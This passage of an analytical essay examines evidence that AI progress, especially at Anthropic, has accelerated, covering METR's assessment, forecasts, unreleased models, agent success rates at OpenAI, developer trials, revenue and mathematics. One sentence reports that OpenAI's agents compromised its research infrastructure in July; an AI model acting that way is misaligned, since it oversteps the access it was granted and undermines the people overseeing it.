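All three forecasts for February fall within METR's range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra's revised forecast of over 100 hours is close to what the fastest of the three trends implies.

That forecast may be impossible to score. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra doubted that METR could write enough new tasks of the same kind to measure time horizons through the end of the year. Time horizons might also grow differently for very long tasks, because a month-long project is often a collection of smaller jobs, while a one-hour bug fix is hard to divide between people. If AI agents can reliably do 80-hour jobs and split larger projects into pieces of that size, their measured time horizon could rise sharply without a matching increase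 in the underlying rate of progress, and a forecast based on the recent rate would be too low.

Other specialists also expected a smaller speed-up than the roughly twofold one METR estimated at Anthropic in November. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. METR's estimate covers speed-up from all causes, so it may not be directly comparable with Greenblatt's figure. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert that guess into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, which is still well above Greenblatt's range.

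Lifland and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. They forecast when an AI company would do better using only AIs for its research than employing the best human researchers without AI. Before METR's report, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In November they all thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

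The new date uses the recent speed, but it isn't evidence that the method works. It depends heavily on METR's estimate of the speed-up, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Nobody will know whether the revision improved the forecast until at least the end of 2027.

Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revisions but argues that forecasters should have made many of them months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their faster internal progress. Mowshowitz also worries that some forecasters have overreacted and treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

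Revisions to a forecast can reveal a flaw in the forecasting even before the forecast resolves. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that an event will happen before 2029. If the forecaster has used all the available evidence, later revisions should average out to zero. Upward revisions year after year are a sign that the forecaster is reacting too slowly to new evidence.

Some published forecasts have moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues compared large surveys of AI researchers from 2022 and 2023. The median forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the one for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power have also moved earlier. But the people behind all these forecasts read the same news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent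 methods would be.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that too few forecasts in the field have resolved to check whether events that forecasters call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. We therefore don't know whether experts or superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, weigh a recent change of speed better than a simple average of two trend lines does.

### How much warning the recent rate gave

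In December 2025, someone using the old speed of 8 points a year would have expected the frontier to reach Claude Fable 5's score in mid-November 2026, about five months after the model's actual release. Someone using the recent speed would have expected it in mid-June, within days of the release.

Using the recent speed improved the forecast more on METR's scale. Starting from one hour in February 2025, the long-run doubling time of seven months gives 16 hours in June 2027. The recent doubling time of 104 days gives 16 hours in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. METR published the 104-day figure in March 2025, so anyone who trusted it had 13 months of warning. With the revised figure of 143 days, the forecast would have been September 2026, about five months too late but nine months closer than the long-run forecast.

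Few people would have acted on the 104-day figure, because METR itself couldn't rule out that it was noise. Those who waited for Epoch AI's first estimate of the trend break, in late 2025, had about six months of warning before Claude Fable 5 but none before o1-mini and o1.

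## What do unreleased models show before the public sees them?

An AI company can measure its own rate of progress before it releases a model. It can score the model during training, and its staff then test it and use it in their own work, often for weeks or months, before customers get it. A speedup should therefore show up in the company's private charts before it shows up in public ones. Anthropic has now disclosed enough dates and scores, partly through METR, to estimate roughly how much sooner.

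### How long models stay inside

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations. The public first got a model of that class nine weeks later, when Claude Fable 5 came out. The full delay was longer, since Anthropic had to train and test Mythos Preview before announcing it.

The Indian Express reports when the three unreleased models that METR found at Anthropic finished training: Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. All three were still private when METR published its assessment on 5 November, at least 14 weeks after Model 2 finished training and at least five weeks after Model 3 did. METR also came across a model from 2022 that Anthropic never released.

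A reasonable estimate of the lead time, based on these few cases from one company, is two to four months. When progress is faster, unreleased models get further ahead of public ones in that time. At 15 points a year, roughly Anthropic's earlier speed on its own index, the AECI, the gap is 2.5 to 5 points. At the recent speed of 29 points a year, it is about 5 to 10 points.

The actual gap may be smaller. dprkay noticed that on METR's chart, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each have the same date as a public model, and that the scores in each pair differ by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, which is three weeks of progress at the recent speed. dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. If so, the public already had something close to what Anthropic was using.

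Unreleased models can also distort a trend line if the chart dates some models by their release and others by the end of their training. Suppose a company's models improve by a steady 15 points a year, and it releases each one two months after training ends. If the chart shows public models at their release dates and private ones at the end of training, the private ones will sit 2.5 points above the public models' trend line. That would look like acceleration even though the rate of improvement hadn't changed.

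### The AECI and the system cards

Anthropic built the AECI by adapting Epoch AI's method. According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and combines these with Epoch AI's public data. Few scores link the two datasets, so an AECI score can't be compared directly with a public ECI score. To measure acceleration, Anthropic chooses an earlier model as the point where the trend bends and compares the slopes before and after it.

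Because there are few models after the bend, the estimated speedup depends heavily on which model Anthropic picks as the bend. In April, Anthropic published two estimates in its system card for Mythos Preview (the technical report that accompanies the model). With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the bend one release later, at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. Most of the difference comes from Mythos Preview's single high score, which the first estimate spreads over more than four months and the second over two.

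Later estimates were less dramatic. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model was not close to replacing its researchers and that AI had not dramatically accelerated progress. By late September, according to Mowshowitz, the company put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5. The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Haiku 5.5, its third AI model in a month* reported that Claude Haiku 5.5 came out in early October. That model's card gave a figure of 1.7 times.

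| Published | Speed-up | What it includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2026, Mythos Preview card | 1.86 or 4.28 | Bend at Opus 4.5 or at Opus 4.6 |
| September 2026, Opus 5.5 card | at least 1.5 | |
| October 2026, Haiku 5.5 card | 1.7 | Not the newest unreleased models |
| November 2026, METR | 1.9 | Newer unreleased models as well |

METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because METR added results from newer unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But the increase from 1.5 to 1.9 in six weeks isn't good evidence that the speed-up was growing, because 1.5 is a minimum and both numbers are inside METR's 95% interval.

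Private data also didn't remove the detection lag. METR dates the change to October 2025. Anthropic's own scores first showed a bend six months later, in April 2026, and that bend then depended on one model. METR confirmed the change after 13 months. A company that sees its models two to four months early still has to wait for enough models to confirm a change.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

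Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers, working between 12 August and 29 October, saw scores for unreleased models, records of how training had become more efficient, headcounts, staff surveys, and figures for compute, code written and spending on running AI agents. Anthropic also showed them its forecasts for a future model. They interviewed about 15 key staff on a wide range of topics, but not the most sensitive ones. Anthropic turned down a small number of their data requests.

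METR takes no payment for such work and relies on donations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

In the main result, AECI scores rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, which means the company made between 18 and 34 months of its earlier progress in a year. METR repeated the calculation with other statistical methods, with different benchmarks and without certain models. Rodriguez reports that almost every version still showed scores rising at around twice the earlier rate.

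The speed-up looks smaller when METR compares Anthropic with other developers instead of with its own past. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests, which would have made Anthropic look further behind than it was. Catching up can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Fable 5.2 went almost four points ahead of Google's best model on the public ECI in November.

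Naam had made a similar argument in April, when Mythos Preview moved Claude from well below OpenAI's models to slightly above them. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz thought the comparison was meaningful but drew a different conclusion. He argued that if the index has always underrated Claude models, and a new Claude model no longer scores low, something about Claude has changed, and forecasts for the next Claude should account for that.

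METR bases its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the staff on the project now believe that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Some disagreement remains within the team, according to the version published by uncutnews.ch.

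METR says its estimate could be too low if some growth rates have risen again recently, or if Anthropic automates more of its research. It says the estimate could also be too high, because the AECI consists mostly of tasks with easily checked answers or because Anthropic's early progress was unusually slow.

A slow start makes the speedup look larger, because the speedup is the current rate divided by the earlier one. If Anthropic's normal rate was 18 points a year instead of 15, its current rate of 29 is only 1.6 times as fast. Epoch AI's public scores give some evidence of a slow start, since they show Anthropic gaining only about nine points a year between February and September 2025, just before the speedup.

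### Is AI the cause?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, partly by ruling out other causes. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute didn't start to grow faster. According to Rodriguez's summary, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't have kept it going for a year.

Some critics still think compute is responsible. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, mentions the objection that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. This doesn't contradict METR's statement, which is about training compute. Companies also need compute to run experiments and AI agents, so spending on agents would speed up research through both compute and AI.

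Anthropic's researchers don't all credit AI either. dprkay points out that two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, disclosing only that it wasn't AI. nostalgebraist's explanation, larger-scale reinforcement learning, would also be a cause other than AI assistance.

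The bend comes in October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. That may be too soon for AI help to have caused it, because better tools need time to produce better models. dprkay would expect a delay of perhaps three to six months for improvements in the first stage of training, so help that began in October should show up in the models of 2026, starting with Mythos Preview. But Anthropic interviewed the people behind that model's gains and attributed the ones it could identify to human research. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, so the case for AI as a cause depends mainly on what happened later.

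Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic grades its research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and Claude "leads" a task when it does most of it from a general instruction, with a human supervising. The increase is large, but it began at least four months after the bend. The scale also doesn't measure how much sooner the work gets done.

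In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated in April that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. By October, the average estimate for the newest internal model was about 12 times, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these polls very weak evidence because people answered quickly and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

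METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the question. METR's own research has also found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* complains that readers couldn't tell what the April poll had asked or how long people had spent on it. It argues that if Anthropic didn't think the poll meant much, it should have admitted that or left the result out.

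Even accurate answers would leave a wide range. Anthropic estimated in April that AI would have to make its staff about 40 times as productive to double overall progress, because trying out ideas also takes compute. Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold gain in productivity would already speed up progress 1.75 times. One can compare the two by assuming that

speed-up = productivityᵃ

where a is a fixed number. Anthropic's estimate implies that a is 0.19, and Greenblatt's implies 0.40. A productivity gain of 12 times then gives a speed-up of 1.6 or 2.7. The polls are compatible with most of METR's range, so they do little to narrow it.

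Estimates based on the amount of code written rely less on opinion but require more assumptions. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put this figure into several standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful when AI writes most of it. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion. The calculation also estimates researchers' output rather than AI progress, and converting one into the other is uncertain here too.

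One researcher told METR in an interview that Anthropic had found very promising directions only because people could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked. If this happens often, AI is changing which discoveries Anthropic makes as well as how fast it writes code. A handful of such accounts can't show how often it happens.

Together, these measures make it likely that AI helped, and helped more as the year went on. None of them is nearly precise enough to support a figure like 80%.

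### What outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic made the redactions under an agreement that let it remove anything that wasn't already public. METR kept the right to publish its general conclusions and to disclose when a finding depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

The slope of the AECI chart is the easiest part for outsiders to examine. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, compared it with public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but the comparison convinced him. The 80% figure is harder to examine because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

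Outsiders also can't check METR's view that a shortage of compute, data or ideas is unlikely to hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks. METR isn't confident about this conclusion, and its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information, so scrutiny from other experts would have been more useful here than anywhere else in the report.

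Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argues that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would help other companies accelerate too. This reason is plausible, but it would apply most strongly to the evidence that could establish what caused the speed-up.

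Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who works at METR, agrees that the debate needs far more concrete evidence. Some critics also doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic when its access depends on the company's permission.

The redactions also affect the argument over the chart. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, answers critics of the trend line by pointing out that METR didn't rely mainly on it. The line is just the part that Anthropic allowed METR to publish. METR says it took the doubling more seriously because of the unpublished evidence, which readers can't assess for themselves.

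### A jump, a steeper line or both

In April, Mowshowitz didn't regard Mythos Preview as a break in the trend, after allowing for its larger size and the time that had passed. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, also from April, supported this view. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the older trend line, within the normal error, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at the old speed. However, the announcements were only nine days apart, so Mythos Preview had little time to help with Opus 4.7.

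A jump and a steeper slope look much the same at first. The table shows how far the newest large model would be above the old trend of 15 points a year in three simple cases.

| Date | Jump of 6 points in April 2026, old slope | Slope doubles in October 2025, no jump | Jump of 6 points in April 2026, then 1.63 times the old slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2026 | 6 | 7.5 | 6 |
| October 2026 | 6 | 15 | 10.7 |
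| April 2027 | 6 | 22.5 | 15.5 |

In April the three cases are within 1.5 points of one another, so Mythos Preview's result alone couldn't distinguish them. Six months later, the case with only a jump is well below the other two. METR's unreleased models come from this later period, so their results could rule out that case when the public models' results couldn't.

They are much less useful for telling the other two cases apart. Toby Ord argues that Mythos came from a much bigger training run and that allowing for the one-off gain from this leaves a slope about 1.4 times the old one. dprkay's version with a jump gives 1.63 times. Because Anthropic's staff would also have needed time to benefit from Mythos, dprkay tried another version in which the steeper slope begins ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, and this gives 1.69 times.

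METR's finding about training compute can be read in two ways, and only the first counts against a jump. The first is that Mythos Preview used no more compute than the long-run trend would predict. In that case, dprkay reasons, the later Opus 4.7 and 4.8 must have used much less than the trend, and Mythos only looks like a leap in comparison. The second is only that compute didn't begin to grow faster after Mythos, which leaves room for one large step. Compute figures for each model would show which reading is right, but Anthropic hasn't published them.

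The Opus models are the best evidence that something besides size has changed. When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the recent Opus trend was steeper, at 34.8 points a year compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. If that continued for long, the Opus models would overtake the larger Mythos models. dprkay suspects that part of the gain comes from distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the output of a larger one. Distillation would pass the Mythos jump on to the Opus series after a delay, which would make the Opus trend look steeper for a while. But dprkay doubts that distillation explains the whole gain, because Opus 5.5 and Model 3 are already close to the Mythos line.

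A jump combined with a steeper slope fits these facts better than either alone, and it brings the result closer to what some specialists expected. If the lasting speed-up is 1.4 times and AI accounts for 80% of it, AI contributes a speed-up of about 1.3 times, the top of the range Greenblatt predicted for 2026.

For the next year, Ord's slope implies a gain of about 21 AECI points, dprkay's about 24 and METR's about 29. The lowest and highest differ by half a year of progress at the old speed. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and only recently reached the doubled speed that METR estimates. If so, progress is still speeding up, and all three forecasts could be too low.

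## Does faster progress on tests mean faster change in real work?

METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast applies to well-specified tasks. AI's effects on real work have also grown, but later. Changes in developers' productivity, AI companies' revenue and mathematics all came roughly one to two years after progress on benchmarks sped up in 2024.

### Why checkable tasks may improve faster

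Reinforcement learning, which produced the reasoning models, has a model attempt a problem many times and strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. This requires a way to tell which attempts succeeded. A program that checks a piece of code in one second can grade 86,400 attempts a day, while an expert who needs an hour to judge a research plan can grade about eight. Marcus therefore expects current techniques to work best in fields like coding and mathematics, where formal checks are possible.

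Benchmark makers also need tasks that are easy to grade, so they choose the same kinds. In real workplaces, as Lee points out, tasks depend on other tasks, goals change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the result is any good. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks even within its own test. Some scores also reflect memorization. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models can guess which file contains a bug far more often in the projects used by SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark, than in other projects.

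These are good reasons to expect AI to do worse in real work than on tests, but results from GDPval, an OpenAI test, suggest that it may not improve more slowly there. GDPval contains 1,320 work assignments from 44 occupations, and professionals compare the AI's work with that of human experts without knowing which is which. According to Margondai and colleagues, scores roughly tripled between the 2024 and 2025 generations of models, although the experts still won just over half of the comparisons. However, every GDPval assignment comes with full instructions, which removes much of the messiness of real work.

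### How OpenAI measured its agents' work

The best data on real work come from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described how often coding agents succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate from the records how long each task would have taken a person and to judge whether the agent had completed it. Tasks with uncertain outcomes were left out. Researchers often had to help, intervening at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

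OpenAI published an update in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). Between March and October, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

METR's logistic curve can turn these percentages into rough time horizons. The calculation below treats the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and draws a curve through them for each month.

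| Success rate required | Time horizon in March | Time horizon in October | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The length of task the agents could complete with 50% success grew almost as fast as in METR's trend since 2023, which is a doubling every 4.3 months, but the length at 80% success hardly grew. The results differ because success depended less on a task's length in October than in March, so the curve relating the two was flatter. The 80% figures are much less certain, since they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those in either group.

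On METR's benchmark, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar speeds. Real work may differ because some failures have nothing to do with task length, such as those caused by an unclear request or a broken tool. If 10% of all tasks fail for such reasons, an agent has to complete 89% of the rest to succeed 80% of the time overall. If the log-odds of success also fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, these failures cut the 80% horizon by more than half but the 50% horizon by only about a fifth. However capable the agent became, its success rate could not exceed 90%, which is below the 95% that Epoch AI's *where is my ten minute agi* describes as necessary for many real tasks.

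OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate to agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). This could raise the success rate if researchers learn what agents are good at, or lower it if they trust agents with harder problems.

Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that serve models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Code is usually easier to check automatically than a written explanation, so something other than ease of checking must be lowering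 success on code, perhaps the size of the systems it has to fit into. The classifier may also be more likely to count written work as successful.

### Naam's case against the benchmark trends

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these data to argue that benchmark charts badly exaggerate what AI can do at work and how quickly it is improving. Naam estimates that agents can handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools, so its match with the table above is partly a coincidence.

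Naam converts models' ECI scores into time horizons using the rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points. The resulting horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

The factors of 33 and 41 imply benchmark horizons of about nine and six hours. These are extrapolations, since the longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Four hours is 15 times OpenAI's figure. That ratio is a little low, because OpenAI's agents in October were probably better than a model from April.

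Part of the gap was predictable. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert might be up to ten times as fast. A task that METR records as taking ten hours might therefore take an OpenAI researcher one hour. Naam credits METR and the *AI 2027* forecasters with recognising the problem.

If the gap stayed constant, benchmarks would overstate the length of tasks AI can do in real work, but they would still correctly measure how fast that length was growing, which would help to forecast it. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's rate since 2023, AI would reach each task length in real work about 22 months after reaching it on the benchmark.

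Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. Between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. The calculation from OpenAI's percentages supports this at 80% success but not at 50%, where real work nearly kept up. The four months were also a short and unusual period. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it then put significant new restrictions on its systems, which may have made some tasks harder for agents. Naam is right that there is a gap, but the data don't yet show whether it is growing.

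OpenAI's record of success rates begins in January 2026, so it can't show whether real work accelerated when the benchmarks did. In the months it covers, success at work rose along with the benchmark trend, not before it.

### Far more agents, slightly faster progress

OpenAI's use of agents has grown much faster than any measure of its results. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that the agents' daily work per researcher rose from half an eight-hour workday to 5.7 workdays. According to Infobae, this elevenfold increase happened between May and October. Over a longer period, OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

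A 17% difference between two versions of an index may mean nothing. The full effect of the agents OpenAI used in October also isn't visible yet, because their work will mostly affect later models. But OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to keep up with its figures for code and experiments, since the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck. If agents did half of all research work instantly and people did the other half at their usual speed, research would go only twice as fast.

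OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, but this implied gain is well below even the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview in April.

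Google's evidence is harder to interpret because it is mixed. In October, Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief as Gemini narrows* (2026) reports that on 30 November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited faster model development to AI systems that help build their successors. The situation may have changed between the two statements, but the October finding came from a formal assessment, and Mint reported no figures from Kavukcuoglu.

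### METR's trials with software developers

Records of agents' successes don't show how much time people save. METR measured this directly by paying developers to work on their own open-source projects and randomly choosing which tasks they could use AI for. Between February and June 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, according to a February update (METR, 2026). The developers believed AI was making them about 20% faster.

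By then, the faster trend on benchmarks was about a year old. It may not yet have helped these developers partly because using AI takes time even when it fails. Suppose that instructing an agent and checking its work takes 40% as long as doing the task by hand, and that the developer has to redo every failed task from the beginning. With a success rate of 20%, the average task takes 20% longer than it would without AI. If the success rate doubles to 40%, the average task takes as long as it would without AI. If it doubles again to 80%, the developer saves 40% of the time.

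METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. The original developers now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference.

The original developers went from being 19% slower with AI to 18% faster, an improvement by a factor of about 1.45. If the errors in the two trials are independent, this change is roughly 2.3 standard errors, so it is probably real. Over about the same period, the best time horizon on METR's test increased fivefold.

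METR thinks the second trial understates the benefit of AI because the developers who gain most from it were the least willing to take part. Many refused to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

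Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four, which is 23% overall. If the developer submits only the first six to a trial, the trial would measure a saving of 5%.

The problem gets worse as AI improves, because more developers refuse to work without it and they hold back more tasks. A real acceleration could therefore leave the measured saving unchanged. Developers who run several agents at once also find it hard to say how long each task took. METR now regards the trial's results as very weak evidence for the size of the speed-up and is redesigning the study. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, or give everyone the same fixed tasks.

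The trials do support a delay between faster progress on benchmarks and time saved in real work. AI was already improving faster on benchmarks in 2024, but it still slowed experienced developers down in the first half of 2025 and probably began to save them time only late that year.

### Revenue

Todd's favourite measure of AI progress is revenue, because it is hard to game. Unlike share prices, which depend on expectations, revenue measures what customers are already paying. Todd compiled the revenue of the frontier companies, leaving out Google's Gemini because its revenue is hard to separate from the rest of Google's.

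| Period | Growth in a year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 3.2 times | 7.1 months |
| 2025 | 4.7 times | 5.4 months |
| Early 2026, annualised | 8 times | 4 months |

Revenue growth seems to have clearly accelerated, and it did so after benchmark progress. It was higher in 2025 than in 2024, when the ECI trend steepened, and rose again a few months after the break in Anthropic's own trend in October 2025. A delay makes sense, since customers can't pay for a model before its release and many need time to find uses for it.

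However, total revenue growth can speed up even if no company's growth does. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose they keep growing 3.5-fold and tenfold, and Anthropic starts with 10% of the total. Total revenue then grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, only because Anthropic makes up a growing share of it. Todd's figures follow a similar pattern, so this shift may explain most of the speed-up.

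Anthropic's revenue grew faster than usual in early 2026, tripling in three months. At that pace it would grow 81-fold in a year, but Todd doubts that Anthropic can find enough computing power to keep it up. Limited computing power also makes revenue a less reliable measure of capability, because a company that runs out of chips can't sell more even if its models improve, and it can earn more by raising prices without improving them.

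The rental price of AI chips is another sign of demand. It had been falling by about 30% a year, but it rose by about 30% in the four months before Todd's analysis in spring 2026. More capable coding agents are a likely reason, because they make each hour of computing worth more to customers. A chip shortage would also raise the price, so the price alone doesn't show how much of the rise came from better AI.

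### Open problems in mathematics

The most abrupt change outside benchmarks has been in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong post by djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. That pace is 16 times the earlier record of four in a year.

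In mathematics, AI test scores rose well before AI solved prominent open problems. Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia scored 95.1% on a set of difficult Olympiad-level problems, up from 65.7% for its predecessor in July 2025, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't and mostly gets everything*. But when researchers tried Aletheia on 700 open problems in December 2025, only 6.5% of the answers they could clearly evaluate were useful. Within a year, AI was solving far more prominent problems. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reported that in September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

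The public rate of progress showed no early sign of a change this large. The frontier stayed close to Epoch AI's trend line until November, when the wave of results was already well under way. This is partly because companies used unreleased models, which the public ECI doesn't include.

The number of open math problems solved per month can also jump even if AI improves at a steady rate. The best mathematicians have tried and failed to solve these problems, so a system below their level solves almost none. Once a system gets past that level, it can work through problems that have accumulated over decades. Success also attracts more people and computing power to the remaining problems.

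For the same reason, a later fall in the count wouldn't show that AI had slowed down. Fewer of the 100 problems are left, and they are probably harder on average than the ones already solved.

Mathematics is also a field where computers can check many answers, so it fits the idea that AI changes checkable work first. But AI's results aren't limited to the kind that is easiest to check. Counterexamples are often simple to verify, yet djbinder found that they made up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

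## How quickly do financial markets respond?

Investors have reacted within days to AI products that threaten particular companies. They also seem to react to major model releases, partly before the release date. It is much less clear whether they react to a change in the rate of progress, because they learn several things at once from a new model.

Share prices could in principle move long before revenue does. A share is a claim on profits many years ahead, so its price should change as soon as investors change their expectations of those profits.

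### How an event study works

Economists use event studies to estimate how much a piece of news moved a price. They start from the abnormal return, which is the actual return minus the return that the market's movement predicts:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is the share's usual daily drift, which is small enough to ignore over a few days. Researchers estimate both from earlier data, then add up the abnormal returns over the days around the news.

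Suppose a chipmaker's stock has a β of 1.5. On Monday an AI company releases a model that needs fewer chips, and newspapers start covering it on Thursday.

| Day | Market return | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | +0.4% | +0.6% | +1.1% | +0.5% |
| Tuesday | −0.6% | −0.9% | −1.4% | −0.5% |
| Wednesday | +0.2% | +0.3% | −0.2% | −0.5% |
| Thursday | −2.0% | −3.0% | −8.0% | −5.0% |
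| Friday | +1.0% | +1.5% | +4.5% | +3.0% |

The estimated effect is +0.5% on the release date, −5% on Thursday and −2.5% over the week. Someone who picks Thursday after seeing the prices is searching for the largest movement, as is someone who picks a trend break from a chart. A longer window avoids this but includes more unrelated news. If daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, Thursday's fall is 2.5 standard errors. The fall over the week is 0.6 standard errors, because the standard error over five days is 2 × √5, or about 4.5 points.

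From a single release, investors may get news about a product (a company now sells a tool for lawyers), the level of capability (AI can do tasks it couldn't do before) and the rate of progress (the next models will probably arrive sooner than expected). To show that markets price in news about the rate of progress, a study has to separate the effect of that news from the effects of the other two kinds.

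### Software shares in early 2026

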